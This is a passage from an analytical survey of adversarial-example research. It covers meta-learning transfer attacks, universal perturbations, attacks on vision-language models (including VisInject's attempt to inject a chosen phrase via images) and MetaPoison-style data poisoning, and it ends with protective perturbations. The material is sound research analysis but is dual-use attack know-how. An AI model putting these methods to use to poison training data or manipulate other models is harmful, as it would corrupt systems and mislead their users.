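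Untargeted attacks, which succeed if the model gives any wrong label, left less room for improvement. TI-DIM alone fooled six unseen models 92.1% of the time on average, and adding MGAA raised this to 94.7%. The gains were larger on some resistant models for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten categories. On one adversarially trained ResNet-18, MGAA raised TI-DIM's success rate from 46.69% to 68.77%.

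Qin, Xiong and colleagues found a similar pattern on CIFAR-10 in *Training Meta-Surrogate Model for Transferable Adversarial Attack* (2023), where they ran MGAA and the momentum attack with eight surrogates of their own. On five normally trained targets, MGAA averaged 76.4% and momentum 79.0%. On two adversarially trained targets, MGAA did much better, with 55.2% against 28.6% on one and 52.9% against 38.0% on the other. MGAA therefore had an advantage only on the adversarially trained models, the opposite of the result for DIM's targeted attacks on ImageNet.

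Fang and colleagues tested LLTA on 15 targets. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate and any wrong label counted as a success, its average success rate was 75.87%. Removing the meta-learning step reduced this to 62.20%, and keeping that step but fixing the decay factors reduced it to 62.35%, so the held-out test and the variety of the tasks mattered about equally. Random resizing added only 2.76 percentage points.

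LLTA did less well on models unlike its surrogate. It succeeded 91% to 96% of the time on other ResNets, DenseNets and VGG-16, but only 66.7% to 72.5% of the time on three Inception-type networks. On four adversarially trained networks it averaged 46.18%, compared with 39.35% for the best of the other single-surrogate attacks in the comparison. Random changes to one network's gradient seem to cover only part of the difference between architectures.

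Fang and colleagues also submitted altered versions of 100 photographs to Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service that returns a list of labels for an image. An attack succeeded if the top label for the original photograph was missing from the list for the altered one. LLTA succeeded on 42 photographs. LinBP, an attack that skips some of the network's nonlinear steps in the gradient calculation, succeeded on 37, and SGM, which uses one fixed decay factor, succeeded on 22.

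The gap between LLTA's 42 successes and LinBP's 37 is within chance. Even if LLTA succeeded on all of LinBP's 37 photographs and on five more, all five would favour the same method once in 16 times if the two methods were equally good. LLTA's lead over SGM is too large to dismiss as chance. The test therefore shows that a perturbation made on one public network can change a commercial service's answers, but not that LLTA does this better than LinBP.

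### Extra computation as an explanation

Both methods compute many more gradients than the attacks they improve on, and the extra gradients might explain the improvement. With eight trial steps on five models, MGAA computes 41 gradients per iteration, while a plain attack on all ten models computes ten. Yuan and colleagues report 67 seconds per image for TI-DIM with MGAA and 19 seconds without it.

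They also compared the two at nearly equal time, giving MGAA ten iterations (21 seconds) and plain TI-DIM forty (19 seconds). Average success on the six unseen models was 94.0% with MGAA and 92.1% without. The advantage was 1.7 points with DIM and 2.5 points with momentum, although the plain momentum attack had somewhat less time than MGAA. More iterations of the plain attack evidently do not close the gap, but the gap is small. In all these attacks, any wrong label counted as success, and the paper has no equal-time comparison for targeted attacks, where the gains were largest.

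The targeted results also suggest that MGAA is partly a better optimiser. With DIM, success on the ten models in the pool rose from 67.43% to 95.10%, almost as large a rise as on the unseen models. If the plain attack's main fault were overfitting to the pool, it should already have done well on those ten models. Yuan and colleagues leave explaining the large targeted improvement to future work.

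Results with different numbers of trial steps support the same conclusion. With a single trial step, the case closest to the first-order expansion, TI-DIM with MGAA averaged 92.0% on the six unseen models, no better than TI-DIM alone, though it computed only six gradients per iteration. The average rose to 93.2% with two trial steps, 94.3% with five and 94.7% with eight. Eight steps can move a pixel by half the budget, and LLTA's trial perturbation uses the full budget. The expansion is an approximation for small steps, so it is a weak guide to the effect of moves this large.

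LLTA's meta-learning step improves the result by 13.67 points, but it also adds gradient calculations at ten query tasks, five times per iteration. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that the method is slow and report no comparison at equal computing time, so it is still unclear whether the gain comes from the meta-learning step itself or from the extra computation.

### Flat optima shared by several models

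*Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks* explains transfer by the shape of the loss around the finished image. Here it is convenient to reverse the sign of the loss, so that the attacker wants it to be low. Let $p_i$ be the point nearest to $x$ at which model $i$'s loss has a minimum, and let $H_i$ be the Hessian there. Close to the minimum, the loss is approximately

$$L_i(p_i) + \tfrac12 (x-p_i)^\top H_i\,(x-p_i).$$

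The second part is what the attacker loses by using $x$ instead of $p_i$, the best point for model $i$. It is small if the loss is flat (small $H_i$) or if $x$ is near $p_i$. In one dimension, suppose a perturbation is at its surrogate's minimum, 2 units from the target's. The attacker loses 2 if the target's curvature is 1, but only 0.5 if it is 0.25.

This account is related to the gradient agreement that MGAA rewards. *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks* derives an upper limit on the average squared distance between $x$ and the models' minima:

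$$\frac1n\sum_i\|x-p_i\|^2 \;\le\; -\frac{2M}{n}\sum_{j<i} g_i\cdot g_j,$$

where $M$ depends on the curvature. Larger inner products between the models' gradients give a lower limit, and so minima that lie closer together. But the proof assumes that $x$ already minimises the models' joint loss, where their gradients add up to zero. At such a point, the sum of the inner products cannot be positive, and it reaches its maximum of zero only when every gradient is zero. The inequality therefore does not directly apply to MGAA's earlier iterations, when the gradients still point somewhere together.

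Flatness and agreement can also conflict. If the support and query models were identical, MGAA's extra term would be $\alpha\|g\|^2$, which favours steep places. To find flat places, the program in *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks* does the reverse. It first steps *against* the attacker's goal, measures the gradient there and then steps towards the goal. Yuan and colleagues and Fang and colleagues did not measure how flat their solutions were, so flatness is only a possible explanation of their results.

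*Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks* tests the two ideas separately. One version of its attack adds the search for flatness to momentum, and another adds the search for agreement. The second version updates the image on each surrogate in turn, then moves it in the overall direction of those updates, much as Reptile does with a model's weights. The table shows success rates when all four surrogates were ordinary ResNets.

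| Target | Momentum | Momentum and flatness | Momentum and agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 (convolutional) | 90.8% | 96.7% | 99.1% |
| GoogLeNet (convolutional) | 87.7% | 94.2% | 98.3% |
| ViT-B/16 (transformer) | 52.9% | 61.9% | 48.8% |
| Swin-S (transformer) | 60.3% | 70.8% | 59.5% |

Flatness helped on every target in the table. Agreement helped more on the convolutional networks, which are built like the surrogates, but slightly reduced success on the transformers. Directions on which four ResNets agree may be specific to that kind of network.

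The result was different with six surrogates, one of which was an adversarially trained transformer. Rewarding agreement among the sampled models then gave a success rate on ViT-B/16 nearly 30 points higher than momentum alone. This is the strongest evidence that the choice of surrogates matters as much as the procedure. An attacker who rewards agreement assumes that the target resembles at least some of the sampled models.

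The complete attack, which combines both searches, takes about twice as much computation per iteration as momentum. It beat its competitors at every iteration count tested, and five of its iterations were enough to beat them. Extra computation is therefore unlikely to explain this attack's advantage, though it may still explain the advantages of MGAA and LLTA.

*Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) distinguishes zeroth-order flatness, which concerns changes in the loss around the image, from first-order flatness, which concerns the gradient there. Its attack had the highest success rates on all six pairs of four surrogate networks. Seeking both kinds of flatness worked better than seeking either alone.

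### Learning a surrogate or a generator

MGAA and LLTA optimise a separate perturbation for each image and carry nothing over to the next. Two later methods store what is learned in a network's weights.

Qin and colleagues train a new surrogate, the meta-surrogate model, whose only purpose is to be attacked. For each training image, their program attacks the current meta-surrogate and then checks how well the altered image fools a set of ordinary classifiers. It adjusts the meta-surrogate's weights $\theta$ to make the next attack transfer better. In symbols, it seeks

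$$\arg\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{N} L\big(F_i(A(M_\theta, x, y)),\,y\big)\Big],$$

where $A(M_\theta, x, y)$ is the image that results from attacking the meta-surrogate $M_\theta$, and $F_1,\dots,F_N$ are the ordinary classifiers.

Training the meta-surrogate requires differentiating the finished attack with respect to $\theta$. The sign function prevents this because its slope is zero almost everywhere, so Qin and colleagues add smooth versions of the gradient step during training, including one based on the arctangent. They then attack the trained meta-surrogate in the ordinary way.

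On the five normally trained CIFAR-10 targets, the meta-surrogate averaged 94.0% and MGAA averaged 76.4%. The results were much closer on the three resistant targets, where the meta-surrogate scored 56.1%, 58.8% and 17.0%, and MGAA scored 55.2%, 52.9% and 17.9%. The meta-surrogate's training holds out no classifier, since every ordinary classifier contributes to every update, so its advantage on the normally trained targets must come from something other than a held-out test.

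The meta-surrogate's architecture also matters. When Qin and colleagues trained a small residual network against Inception-ResNet v2 alone, attacks on it fooled Inception v3 in 44.7% of cases. Using a simplified Inception network instead raised this to 64.3%, but the best existing attack in the comparison reached 79.6%.

*Learning to Learn Transferable Generative Attack for Person Re-Identification* (Bian, Liu and colleagues, 2024) trains a generator, a network that takes a photograph and produces a perturbation for it. Given a picture of a person, a re-identification system searches camera footage for other pictures of them. The people in the footage are not in the training data, and the target system may have been trained on footage from a different place. An attack on an unknown system therefore has to transfer across images and training data as well as models.

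For each task, the program draws one re-identification model and one dataset for the support step, and a different model and dataset for the query step. It makes a trial update to a copy of the generator's weights and computes a loss that measures how well the updated copy attacks the query model on the query data. It then updates the original generator using the sum of these losses over several tasks. This method is closer to MAML than MGAA is, because it learns a network's weights.

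The pool contains only three models, one for each common design. To add variety, Bian and colleagues randomly erase patches of the perturbation, so that the generator cannot depend on the regions that matter most to one model. They also mix the query model's internal statistics from different datasets to imitate models trained elsewhere. When both the model and the dataset were new, the advantage over earlier attacks, measured by the drop in search accuracy, was 20.0% according to the abstract and 21.5% according to the introduction. When the target's training data were also different, the advantage was 11.3%.

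### Later uses of the idea

Convolutional networks and transformers tend to rely on different parts of a picture. In *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Ensemble Non-Attention*, Zou, Liu and colleagues (2025) covered the areas that a ResNet-18 relied on most. This reduced the accuracy of other convolutional networks by up to 30%, but that of transformers by less than 10%. The difference helps explain why gradients from the two kinds of network disagree, and why agreement among ResNets helped little against transformers.

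The NAMEA attack uses two networks of each kind as surrogates. In its support step, it computes gradients on the whole image. In its query step, it fills the area that matters most to the model with random noise, so that the gradient has to come from the rest of the image. It then adds the two gradients, using the second only outside the noise-filled area. With a budget of 8/255, NAMEA's success rate was on average 9.6 points higher than that of the strongest competing ensemble attack.

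Zou and colleagues describe this as meta-learning in the line of MGAA, but it barely relies on holding out a model. The query step normally uses the same model as the support step, and switching to one with a different architecture, or one chosen at random, hardly changed average success. The query step also starts from the current image rather than from the result of the trial update. Dropping the query step lowered success by 9.2 points and dropping the support step lowered it by 7.4, so both gradients are useful, but the benefit seems to come from the difference between the two views of the image.

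Other recent methods change how much each surrogate counts. Wang and colleagues report high success rates for attacks that adjust these weights according to the surrogates' gradients. They also describe methods that use less computation by obtaining the pool from a single model, as LLTA does. One of these, LGV, continues to train the surrogate at a high learning rate, saves several versions along the way and attacks them in random order.

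Comparing gradients is also a way to choose the pool. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization Framework* (2026) computes the cosine similarity between the gradients of candidate object detectors, which locate things in a picture. It starts with the two least similar detectors, then adds others that differ from those already chosen. Choosing models whose gradients disagree is compatible with MGAA's reward for gradients that agree, because a direction that works on surrogates with little in common is less likely to be a quirk of one design.

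## Sampling inputs: universal perturbations and learned starting points

MGAA and LLTA perturb one image at a time and sample models. An attacker can instead fix the model and sample images, so that each task is a set of images and the perturbation has to work on images that were not used to optimise it.

The algebra of the held-out test stays the same, but $g_s$ and $g_q$ are now one model's gradients on two batches of images. The test therefore makes the optimiser less likely to exploit quirks of particular photographs, but not quirks of the model, because both gradients come from the same weights.

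### A starting point for one more step

Yuan and colleagues designed *Meta Adversarial Perturbations* (MAP) to make attacks faster. An iterated attack computes a new gradient at every step for every image. MAP instead learns one perturbation in advance, which the attacker adds to each new image before taking a single gradient step.

Since the trial perturbation $\delta'$ depends on the original $\delta$, the chain rule gives

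$$\nabla_\delta L_{\text{query}}(\delta') = (I + \alpha H_{\text{support}})\,\nabla L_{\text{query}}(\delta'),$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $H_{\text{support}}$ is the Hessian of the support loss at $\delta$. Yuan and colleagues note that the Hessian term makes this expensive. In their experiments, however, the trial update follows only the sign of the gradient. As with the meta-surrogate, the sign function blocks the gradient, so the Hessian term disappears unless the program smooths the function, which the paper does not mention. MAP as tested therefore seems equivalent to the cheaper version of MAML that ignores this dependence.

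Training also differs from how an attacker uses the result. Training computes one trial update for a whole batch of images and tests it on different images. An attacker using MAP computes a separate step for each image from that image's own gradient, which is an easier problem.

Yuan and colleagues learned each starting point from 100 CIFAR-10 training images, about ten per category, and tested it on 10,000 other images. The budget and the size of the final step were both 8/255. The table shows accuracy on the test images after the attack, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack. In the last column, the starting point used for every network was learned on DenseNet121.

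| Network | One-step attack | Universal perturbation, no step | Own MAP start, one step | DenseNet121's MAP start, one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG11 | 29.3% | 88.9% | 22.0% | 23.1% |
| VGG19 | 49.4% | 83.3% | 36.1% | 32.7% |
| ResNet18 | 41.4% | 45.8% | 20.3% | 21.3% |
| ResNet50 | 35.7% | 33.5% | 17.4% | 16.1% |
| DenseNet121 | 35.5% | 25.5% | 20.8% | 20.8% |
| SENet | 38.2% | 32.5% | 17.6% | 18.1% |
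| MobileNetV2 | 32.8% | 45.8% | 16.3% | 16.9% |

The one-step attack alone reduced ResNet18's accuracy to 41.4%, and starting the attack from MAP reduced it to 20.3%. Across the seven networks, accuracy was 7 to 21 percentage points lower with the learned start than with the one-step attack alone. A start learned from only ten images lowered ResNet18's accuracy by about 15 points.

The ordinary universal perturbation beats the one-step attack on ResNet50, DenseNet121 and SENet, even though it gets no gradient step in this comparison. Yuan and colleagues do not report the obvious control, which is to give the universal perturbation the same gradient step as MAP, or a one-step attack from a random start. Their results therefore show that a learned start helps a one-step attack, but not that the meta-learning is responsible.

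It is also slightly unclear whether the final perturbation stays within the budget. The published algorithm projects the starting point back into the budget but shows no projection after the final step, which could leave a pixel 16/255 from its original value. If the program does project at the end, the learned starting point cannot make the perturbation larger than that of an ordinary one-step attack, so any gain must come from measuring the gradient at a more useful point.

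The benefit of a good start probably depends on how many steps follow it. In *Fast Feature Fool* (2017), Mopuri, Garg and Babu computed universal perturbations for three deep networks, starting either from random noise or from a perturbation made for a smaller network. Starting from the smaller network's perturbation raised the share of changed labels by only 2.25 to 2.49 percentage points, but the optimiser ran in full after either start.

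Defenders can also use learned starts. Fast adversarial training makes each adversarial example in one step, often from a random start. *Boosting Fast Adversarial Training with Learnable Adversarial Initialization* (2021) replaces the random start with one that a generator produces for each image, so the start is no longer universal. This takes two gradient calculations per image.

### Is MAP model-agnostic?

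Yuan and colleagues call their perturbations "model-agnostic" because a starting point learned on one network also works on others. They tested every pairing of the seven networks. Starting points learned on another network always beat the one-step attack, and they left the target network's accuracy at most 4.6 points higher than the starting point learned on the target itself. On VGG19, five of the six starting points from other networks worked better than its own.

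But every one of these attacks includes a gradient step on the target network, so only the starting point for a white-box attack transfers. An attacker with the target's weights could run an ordinary iterated attack instead. The transferred starting point saves computation, but the attacker still needs access to the weights. Lu and colleagues, who learn their starting point with Reptile, avoid that need by running the later steps on surrogate networks.

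The small differences between borrowed and native starts could mean that the networks share weaknesses, or that the extra step along the target's own gradient produces most of the effect. Testing each start without that step would help to separate these explanations, but the paper does not do so. MAP is tested on held-out images, but only its starting point is tested on held-out networks, and the dataset and its ten categories stay the same throughout.

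### Learning the update rule

A shared starting point $\delta_0$ has to be the same size as the images. A handwritten digit from the MNIST collection has 28 × 28 grey pixels, or 784 numbers, while a CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 colour pixels, or 3,072 numbers, so no single $\delta_0$ fits both. Zhao and colleagues call such tasks incongruous, meaning that the variables to be optimised have different shapes. Their method instead learns a rule for updating perturbations, which incongruous tasks can share.

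The rule is a small recurrent network, a type of network that carries a memory from one step to the next. At step $k$ it receives the gradient $g_k$ and its memory $h_{k-1}$, and its output $R_\phi$ changes the perturbation:

$$\delta_k = \delta_{k-1} - R_\phi(g_k, h_{k-1}).$$

The network applies the same weights $\phi$ separately to every number in the image, so it works at any image size. The perturbation starts from random values.

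Each task contains two categories, with two seen and two unseen images from each. The program uses the current rule to build a perturbation for the four seen images, tests it on the four unseen ones, and adjusts $\phi$ to improve the result. This addresses the overfitting to four images described earlier. Zhao and colleagues used 1,000 tasks from each image collection for learning and 100 tasks with different images for testing.

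In one experiment, the rule was learned only from MNIST digits and a small network called LeNet, then also tested on CIFAR-10. The table shows success on unseen images after 200 steps.

| Method | MNIST, LeNet | CIFAR-10, LeNet | CIFAR-10, VGG-11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterated attack | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Earlier universal attack (S-UAP) | 63% | 42% | 38% |
| Learned starting point (MAML) | 100% | not applicable | not applicable |
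| Learned rule, scored on seen images | 100% | 40% | 36% |
| Learned rule, scored on unseen images | 100% | 50% | 48% |

On MNIST, a learned starting point did as well as a learned rule. Unlike a starting point learned on MNIST, the rule can also be used on CIFAR-10, but its success there fell to about half. When Zhao and colleagues included CIFAR-10 tasks in the learning, the rule reached 100% success on CIFAR-10 within 100 steps. It needed 55 steps, compared with 88 for a starting point learned on CIFAR-10. The learned rule therefore mainly saves time on familiar kinds of images, and it transfers only partly to unfamiliar ones.

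Scoring the rule on unseen images seems to help it generalise. The gain on VGG-11 was 12 points. The ten-point gain on LeNet is less certain, because the lower figure has a reported spread of ±10. Zhao and colleagues also prove that the gradients of the two training objectives can differ by at most

$$\sqrt{2}\,G\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1}{D_{\text{tr}}}+\frac{1}{D_{\text{val}}}},$$

where $G$ limits the size of the gradients, $\sigma$ measures how much they vary between images, and $D_{\text{tr}}$ and $D_{\text{val}}$ are the numbers of seen and unseen images. With four of each, the limit is $G\sigma$. With 400 of each, it is a tenth of that. The formula allows a large difference when images are few, but being an upper limit, it does not prove that there is one.

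The attacker in these experiments can query the target model but has no access to its weights. It estimates each gradient by making small random changes to the perturbation and measuring how the loss changes. So although the MNIST-only test holds out a dataset and a model while the rule is learned, the attacker can query the new model at every step of the attack. The method also penalises the total size of the perturbation instead of capping the change to each pixel, so its success rates are not comparable with those at 8/255.

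### Attacking an unknown classification task

So far, the attacker has known which categories the classifier uses. In few-shot learning, someone builds a classifier for new categories from a handful of labelled images. They download a trained encoder and build the classifier on the numbers it computes from each image, called features. A "5-way 1-shot" task has five categories and one labelled image of each.

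Hu, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Generate Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Few-Shot Learning*, consider an attacker who has the encoder but not its training data, and who does not know the later tasks in advance. The attacker adds the same perturbation, with a budget of 10/255, to every picture the new classifier has to label, but does not alter the labelled pictures used to build the classifier.

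Hu and colleagues first tried an earlier universal attack, GAP. Its average success rate was 89.43% on ordinary classifiers, but only 41% to 66% on two kinds of few-shot learner. They attribute the drop to the later tasks having a different form and new categories. Part of the drop may also come from the number of labels. A classifier that guesses at random is wrong 80% of the time in a balanced five-way task, but 99.9% of the time with 1,000 labels. The ordinary and few-shot results also come from different networks.

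Their own method samples 5-way 1-shot tasks from a substitute dataset that the attacker does have. For each task, it computes a prototype $c_k$ for every category $k$, which is the average of the encoder's features for that category's labelled pictures. It then scores a new picture by comparing its features $f_e(x)$ with the prototypes:

$$p(y=k\mid x) = \frac{e^{D(f_e(x),\,c_k)}}{\sum_{j} e^{D(f_e(x),\,c_j)}},$$

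where $D$ is the cosine similarity. The program trains a generator to produce a perturbation that disrupts these scores across many sampled tasks. The division into labelled pictures and new pictures serves only to build and test each classifier. There is no trial update of the perturbation, so this is plain averaging over tasks.

Hu and colleagues added the parts of the method one at a time, attacking an encoder trained on mini-ImageNet, a 100-category subset of ImageNet. The substitute images came from CIFAR-FS, a dataset of much smaller images.

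| How the attacker imitates the later task | Success on 5-way 1-shot tasks |
|---|---|
| Uses the encoder's original 64-way classifier | 65.07% |
| Samples five-way tasks and trains a classifier for each | 70.87% |
| Does the same with the encoder's real training data | 76.75% |
| Samples tasks from substitute data and uses prototypes | 80.04% |
| Also adjusts the loss and softens the labels | 81.56% |

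Prototypes with substitute data did better than trained classifiers with the real data. Hu and colleagues argue that a trained classifier ties the perturbation to the substitute labels, while prototypes let the encoder's features guide it. The final success rate is about what a randomly guessing classifier would produce, so the perturbation had removed nearly all the useful information from the classifier's answers.

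The abstract's gain of "over 16%" is measured against the first row of the table. The gain over the best competing attack, AdvEncoder, which reached 76.68% on the same learner, is about five points. Across six types of few-shot learner built on the same encoder design and dataset, the gain over AdvEncoder ranged from 0.5 to 11.2 points.

The substitute images can be very different from the images under attack. The perturbation succeeded on 76.32% of mini-ImageNet test images when the substitutes were handwritten characters, and on 79.99% when they were traffic signs. The sampled tasks also need only roughly the right number of categories and examples. These experiments hold out more than MAP does, namely the encoder's training data, the later categories and the later tasks, but they do not hold out the encoder itself, so they do not show whether the perturbation would work on an unknown encoder.

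### Models that combine images and text

Two papers from 2026 test universal perturbations on unseen models as well as unseen images. *Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (Zhang, Bai and Huang, 2026) attacks systems that match pictures with captions. Its method, HRA, adds the same perturbation, with a budget of 12/255, to every picture and replaces one word in every caption with a fixed word.

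To compute the image perturbation, HRA takes trial steps ahead and combines the gradients there with the current and previous ones. This resembles MGAA's trial steps, but HRA uses the same images and the same model for the look-ahead, so there is no held-out test. The look-ahead still helps. With CLIP ViT-B/16 as the surrogate, removing it reduced the rate of wrong-caption retrieval from 61.84% to 39.26% on a larger CLIP model and from 40.98% to 34.10% on ALBEF, which has a different architecture. The exact rule is unclear because the paper's equation adds the look-ahead gradient while its algorithm subtracts it.

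The combined success rates don't show how much the replaced word contributes, so the next table lists how often each part of the attack made a model return the wrong picture for a caption. The surrogate is again CLIP ViT-B/16.

| Target | Image perturbation alone | Replaced word alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ResNet50 | 76.35% | 74.37% | 88.54% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 45.72% | 64.84% | 79.35% |
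| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 66.33% | 61.56% | 85.73% |
| ALBEF | 21.23% | 57.95% | 70.28% |
| TCL | 24.38% | 69.12% | 76.95% |

On ALBEF and TCL, the two targets outside the CLIP family, most of the combined attack's success comes from the replaced word. The image perturbation alone succeeds less than a quarter of the time. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that human readers can notice the replaced word, so the combined attack is easier to notice than the image perturbation alone.

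Perturbations made for caption matching also harm performance on other tasks and datasets, but the effect is smaller because the model, dataset and task all differ from those used to make them. With the CLIP surrogate, ALBEF's accuracy at locating the object a phrase describes fell from 51.24% to 32.85%. The captioning model BLIP receives no text that the attacker can change, and its score on CIDEr, a standard measure of caption quality, fell by only 19%, from 131.38 to 106.60.

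*LAMP* (Ishmam, Sarker and colleagues, 2026) studies models that answer questions about several images at once. An attacker who posts pictures online might control only some of the images in a prompt, and might not know their order. LAMP learns two perturbations on the model Mantis-CLIP, each with a budget of 12/255. It trains them to lower the probability of correct answers and to draw the model's attention from the clean images and text towards the altered images, which lets two altered images affect how the model processes the others.

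Ishmam and colleagues tested the perturbations on six other models and five sets of multi-image questions. The average success rate, including on Mantis-CLIP, was 75.8%, compared with 56.3% for the best earlier attacks. They count any incorrect output as a success and do not report how often the models were wrong on unaltered images, so some of these successes may be ordinary mistakes. This might explain why the attack appeared to work better on Qwen-VL-Chat (79.9%) than on its own surrogate (71.9%), although attacks usually work better on the surrogate.

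LAMP's margin over earlier attacks is also uncertain. On Mantis-CLIP, two different earlier attacks have identical success rates to two decimal places on all five sets of questions, which suggests a copying error. In one table, removing the loss that redirects attention lowers success on one set of questions from 73.4% to 70.3%, but in the appendix it lowers success to 61.1%. LAMP is tested on held-out models, questions and images, but the evidence for the size of its effect is weaker than the range of tests suggests.

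Making a model answer wrongly is much easier than making it give a chosen answer. *VisInject* (Liu and Lao, 2026) measured the two separately. Liu and Lao optimised an image over 60 questions and two to four models to elicit a chosen phrase, then used another network to convert the image into a faint perturbation for ordinary photographs, with a budget of 16/255. Of 6,615 answers, 66.4% differed from the answer to the clean photograph, but only 50 (0.756%) contained anything related to the chosen content. Two contained the phrase itself or a close variant. Liu and Lao found that the conversion partly erases the message, so other universal attacks may deliver a message better.

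The models behind the 66.4% average also differed sharply. BLIP-2 did not change any of its 2,205 answers, even when it was one of the surrogates, while the other models changed at least 99% of theirs. Liu and Lao suggest that BLIP-2 may lose the perturbation when it shrinks the image and compresses its features, or that its gradient may have had too little influence on the joint optimisation, but they have not tested these explanations.

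## Sampling training runs: perturbations meant to spoil training

The perturbations discussed so far are added to images given to a trained model. Perturbations can also be added to images before a model trains on them, so that they affect how the model later handles unaltered images. An attacker might do this to plant a particular mistake in someone else's model, which is a form of data poisoning. The owner of some photographs might use what is called a protective perturbation to make them useless for training. In both cases, the perturbation has to work on weights that do not exist when it is made.

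### One problem inside another

Let $X$ be the training images, and let $L_{\text{goal}}$ be a loss that is low when the trained model does what the perturbation's maker wants. The maker has to solve

$$\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ L_{\text{goal}}\big(\theta^*(\delta)\big)\quad\text{where}\quad \theta^*(\delta)=\arg\min_\theta\ L_{\text{train}}(\theta;\,X+\delta).$$

The outer problem is to choose the perturbation. The inner problem is somebody else's entire training run, which produces the weights $\theta^*$.

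To improve $\delta$ by following a gradient, the maker needs to know how the final weights would change if a pixel changed. Training moves the weights by $\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\alpha\nabla_\theta L_{\text{train}}(\theta_t; X+\delta)$, so the effect of a pixel builds up from step to step:

$$\frac{d\theta_{t+1}}{d\delta}=(I-\alpha H_t)\,\frac{d\theta_t}{d\delta}-\alpha\,\frac{\partial^2 L_{\text{train}}}{\partial\theta\,\partial\delta}.$$

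The first term carries forward the effect of all earlier steps, where $H_t$ is the Hessian of the training loss with respect to the weights. The second adds the direct effect of the current step.

The exact calculation needs the weights from every training step. Training for 200 passes through the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10, in batches of 125, takes 80,000 steps. For a network with a million weights of four bytes each, storing one copy per step would take 320 gigabytes, and whoever makes the perturbation would have to repeat the calculation each time they update it.

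Even an exact answer would be of limited use, because the trainer's starting weights and batch order are random. The maker would have fitted the perturbation to a single run that will probably never happen again.

The usual approximation is called unrolling. The maker copies a partly trained surrogate, lets the copy take a few training steps on the perturbed data, and measures the goal loss there. For a single small step,

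$$L_{\text{goal}}(\theta_1)\approx L_{\text{goal}}(\theta_0)-\alpha\, g_{\text{goal}}\cdot g_{\text{train}}(\delta),$$

where both gradients are with respect to the weights. The perturbation affects only the last term. The maker therefore looks for a $\delta$ that turns the training gradient towards the maker's own goal, so that the trainer serves that goal simply by training. A task in this setting is a short stretch of a training run, and the maker samples many such stretches.

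### MetaPoison

Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020) used this approximation in *MetaPoison* to poison deep networks that start from random weights. The attacker picks one image, such as a photo of a bird, and one wrong label, such as "dog". They then slightly alter a small share of the training pictures of dogs, which keep their correct labels. The attack succeeds only if a model trained on the whole collection labels that bird photo a dog. The model's accuracy on other images hardly changes, so the trainer has little reason to suspect an attack.

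The method uses 24 surrogates at different stages of training. Copies of all 24 take two trial steps on the partly altered data, and the program updates the perturbations to lower the average goal loss. It then trains the original surrogates a little further. Any that reach the last stage start again from new random weights.

Perturbations made with one surrogate did not work, and success levelled off at about 24 surrogates. Two trial steps worked better than one, but using up to nine made little further difference. Restarting the surrogates from new weights raised success from 51% to 60% over 100 training runs. Huang and colleagues call this gain modest but significant, though a nine-point gap could easily be due to chance if each figure comes from 100 runs.

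Two steps is a very short look-ahead. In one experiment, the average goal loss never fell far enough for the surrogates to mislabel the chosen image. The perturbations still worked on fully trained models, because a small push at each step adds up over thousands of steps. The loss during optimisation was therefore a poor guide to final success. It levelled off after about 25 updates, while success on newly trained models kept rising up to 200 updates.

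With 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images altered, the attack succeeded in 40% to 90% of cases, depending on the network and the pair of categories. An earlier method, which makes the altered images resemble the chosen image inside a known network, never succeeded against models trained from scratch. Perturbations made on ResNet20 succeeded more than 70% of the time on two other architectures, but those made on VGG13 succeeded much less often on ResNet20. Changes to the learning rate, batch size or random cropping reduced success somewhat.

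Huang and colleagues also tested the attack on Google's AutoML Vision, a service that trains a classifier on a customer's images without revealing its architecture or training method. They used perturbations made on ResNet20 and trained 20 models, two for each of ten chosen birds. With 0.5% of the training images altered, the success rate was above 15%, or about three or four of the 20 models. The attack can therefore work on a commercial service, but 20 models are too few to estimate precisely how often.

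When Huang and colleagues tried to make a model worse at everything, its error rate rose by only a few percentage points. People who want to make their photographs useless for training have a similarly broad aim, but they can alter every photograph they publish.

### Anti-DreamBooth

Personalised image generation is one use that people may want to prevent. A text-to-image diffusion model learns to estimate the random noise mixed into pictures. It generates a picture by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time. DreamBooth trains such a model further on a few photographs of one person, paired with a rare word such as "sks". The user can then ask for pictures of "sks person" in any scene.

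Le, Phung and colleagues (2023), in *Anti-DreamBooth*, perturb a person's photographs so that a model trained on them generates poor pictures. They raise the denoising error,

$$L_{\text{denoise}}(\theta; x)=\mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\,\big\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c)\big\|^2,$$

where $x_t$ is the photograph with noise $\epsilon$ mixed in at level $t$, $c$ is the caption, and $\epsilon_\theta$ is the model's estimate of the noise. Their main version alternates between training and perturbing. It trains a copy of the surrogate on clean photographs, uses that copy to update the perturbations, and then trains the surrogate itself on the perturbed photographs. A simpler version uses one surrogate trained on clean photographs and leaves it unchanged.

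The tests covered 50 people from each of two collections of face photographs, VGGFace2 and CelebA-HQ, with four protected photographs per person. On VGGFace2, a face detector found no face in 7% of the generated pictures without protection, 56% with the simpler version and 63% with the main version. On CelebA-HQ the figures were 10%, 34% and 31%, so the alternating main version was no better there by this measure.

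The protection carried over well between versions of Stable Diffusion, a widely used open model. Perturbations made on version 1.4 prevented face detection in 62% of pictures from version 2.1. Changing the rare word reduced the share of pictures without a detectable face to 34%. With a different training caption, one of the two test prompts again produced detectable faces nearly every time, but they looked much less like the person. Their similarity score was 0.15, compared with 0.63 for unprotected photographs.

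Le and colleagues also tried Astria, a commercial service that uses DreamBooth. They tested one person under each of two model settings. The protected photographs led to visibly worse pictures, but the paper includes only examples of these and no measurements.

### MetaCloak

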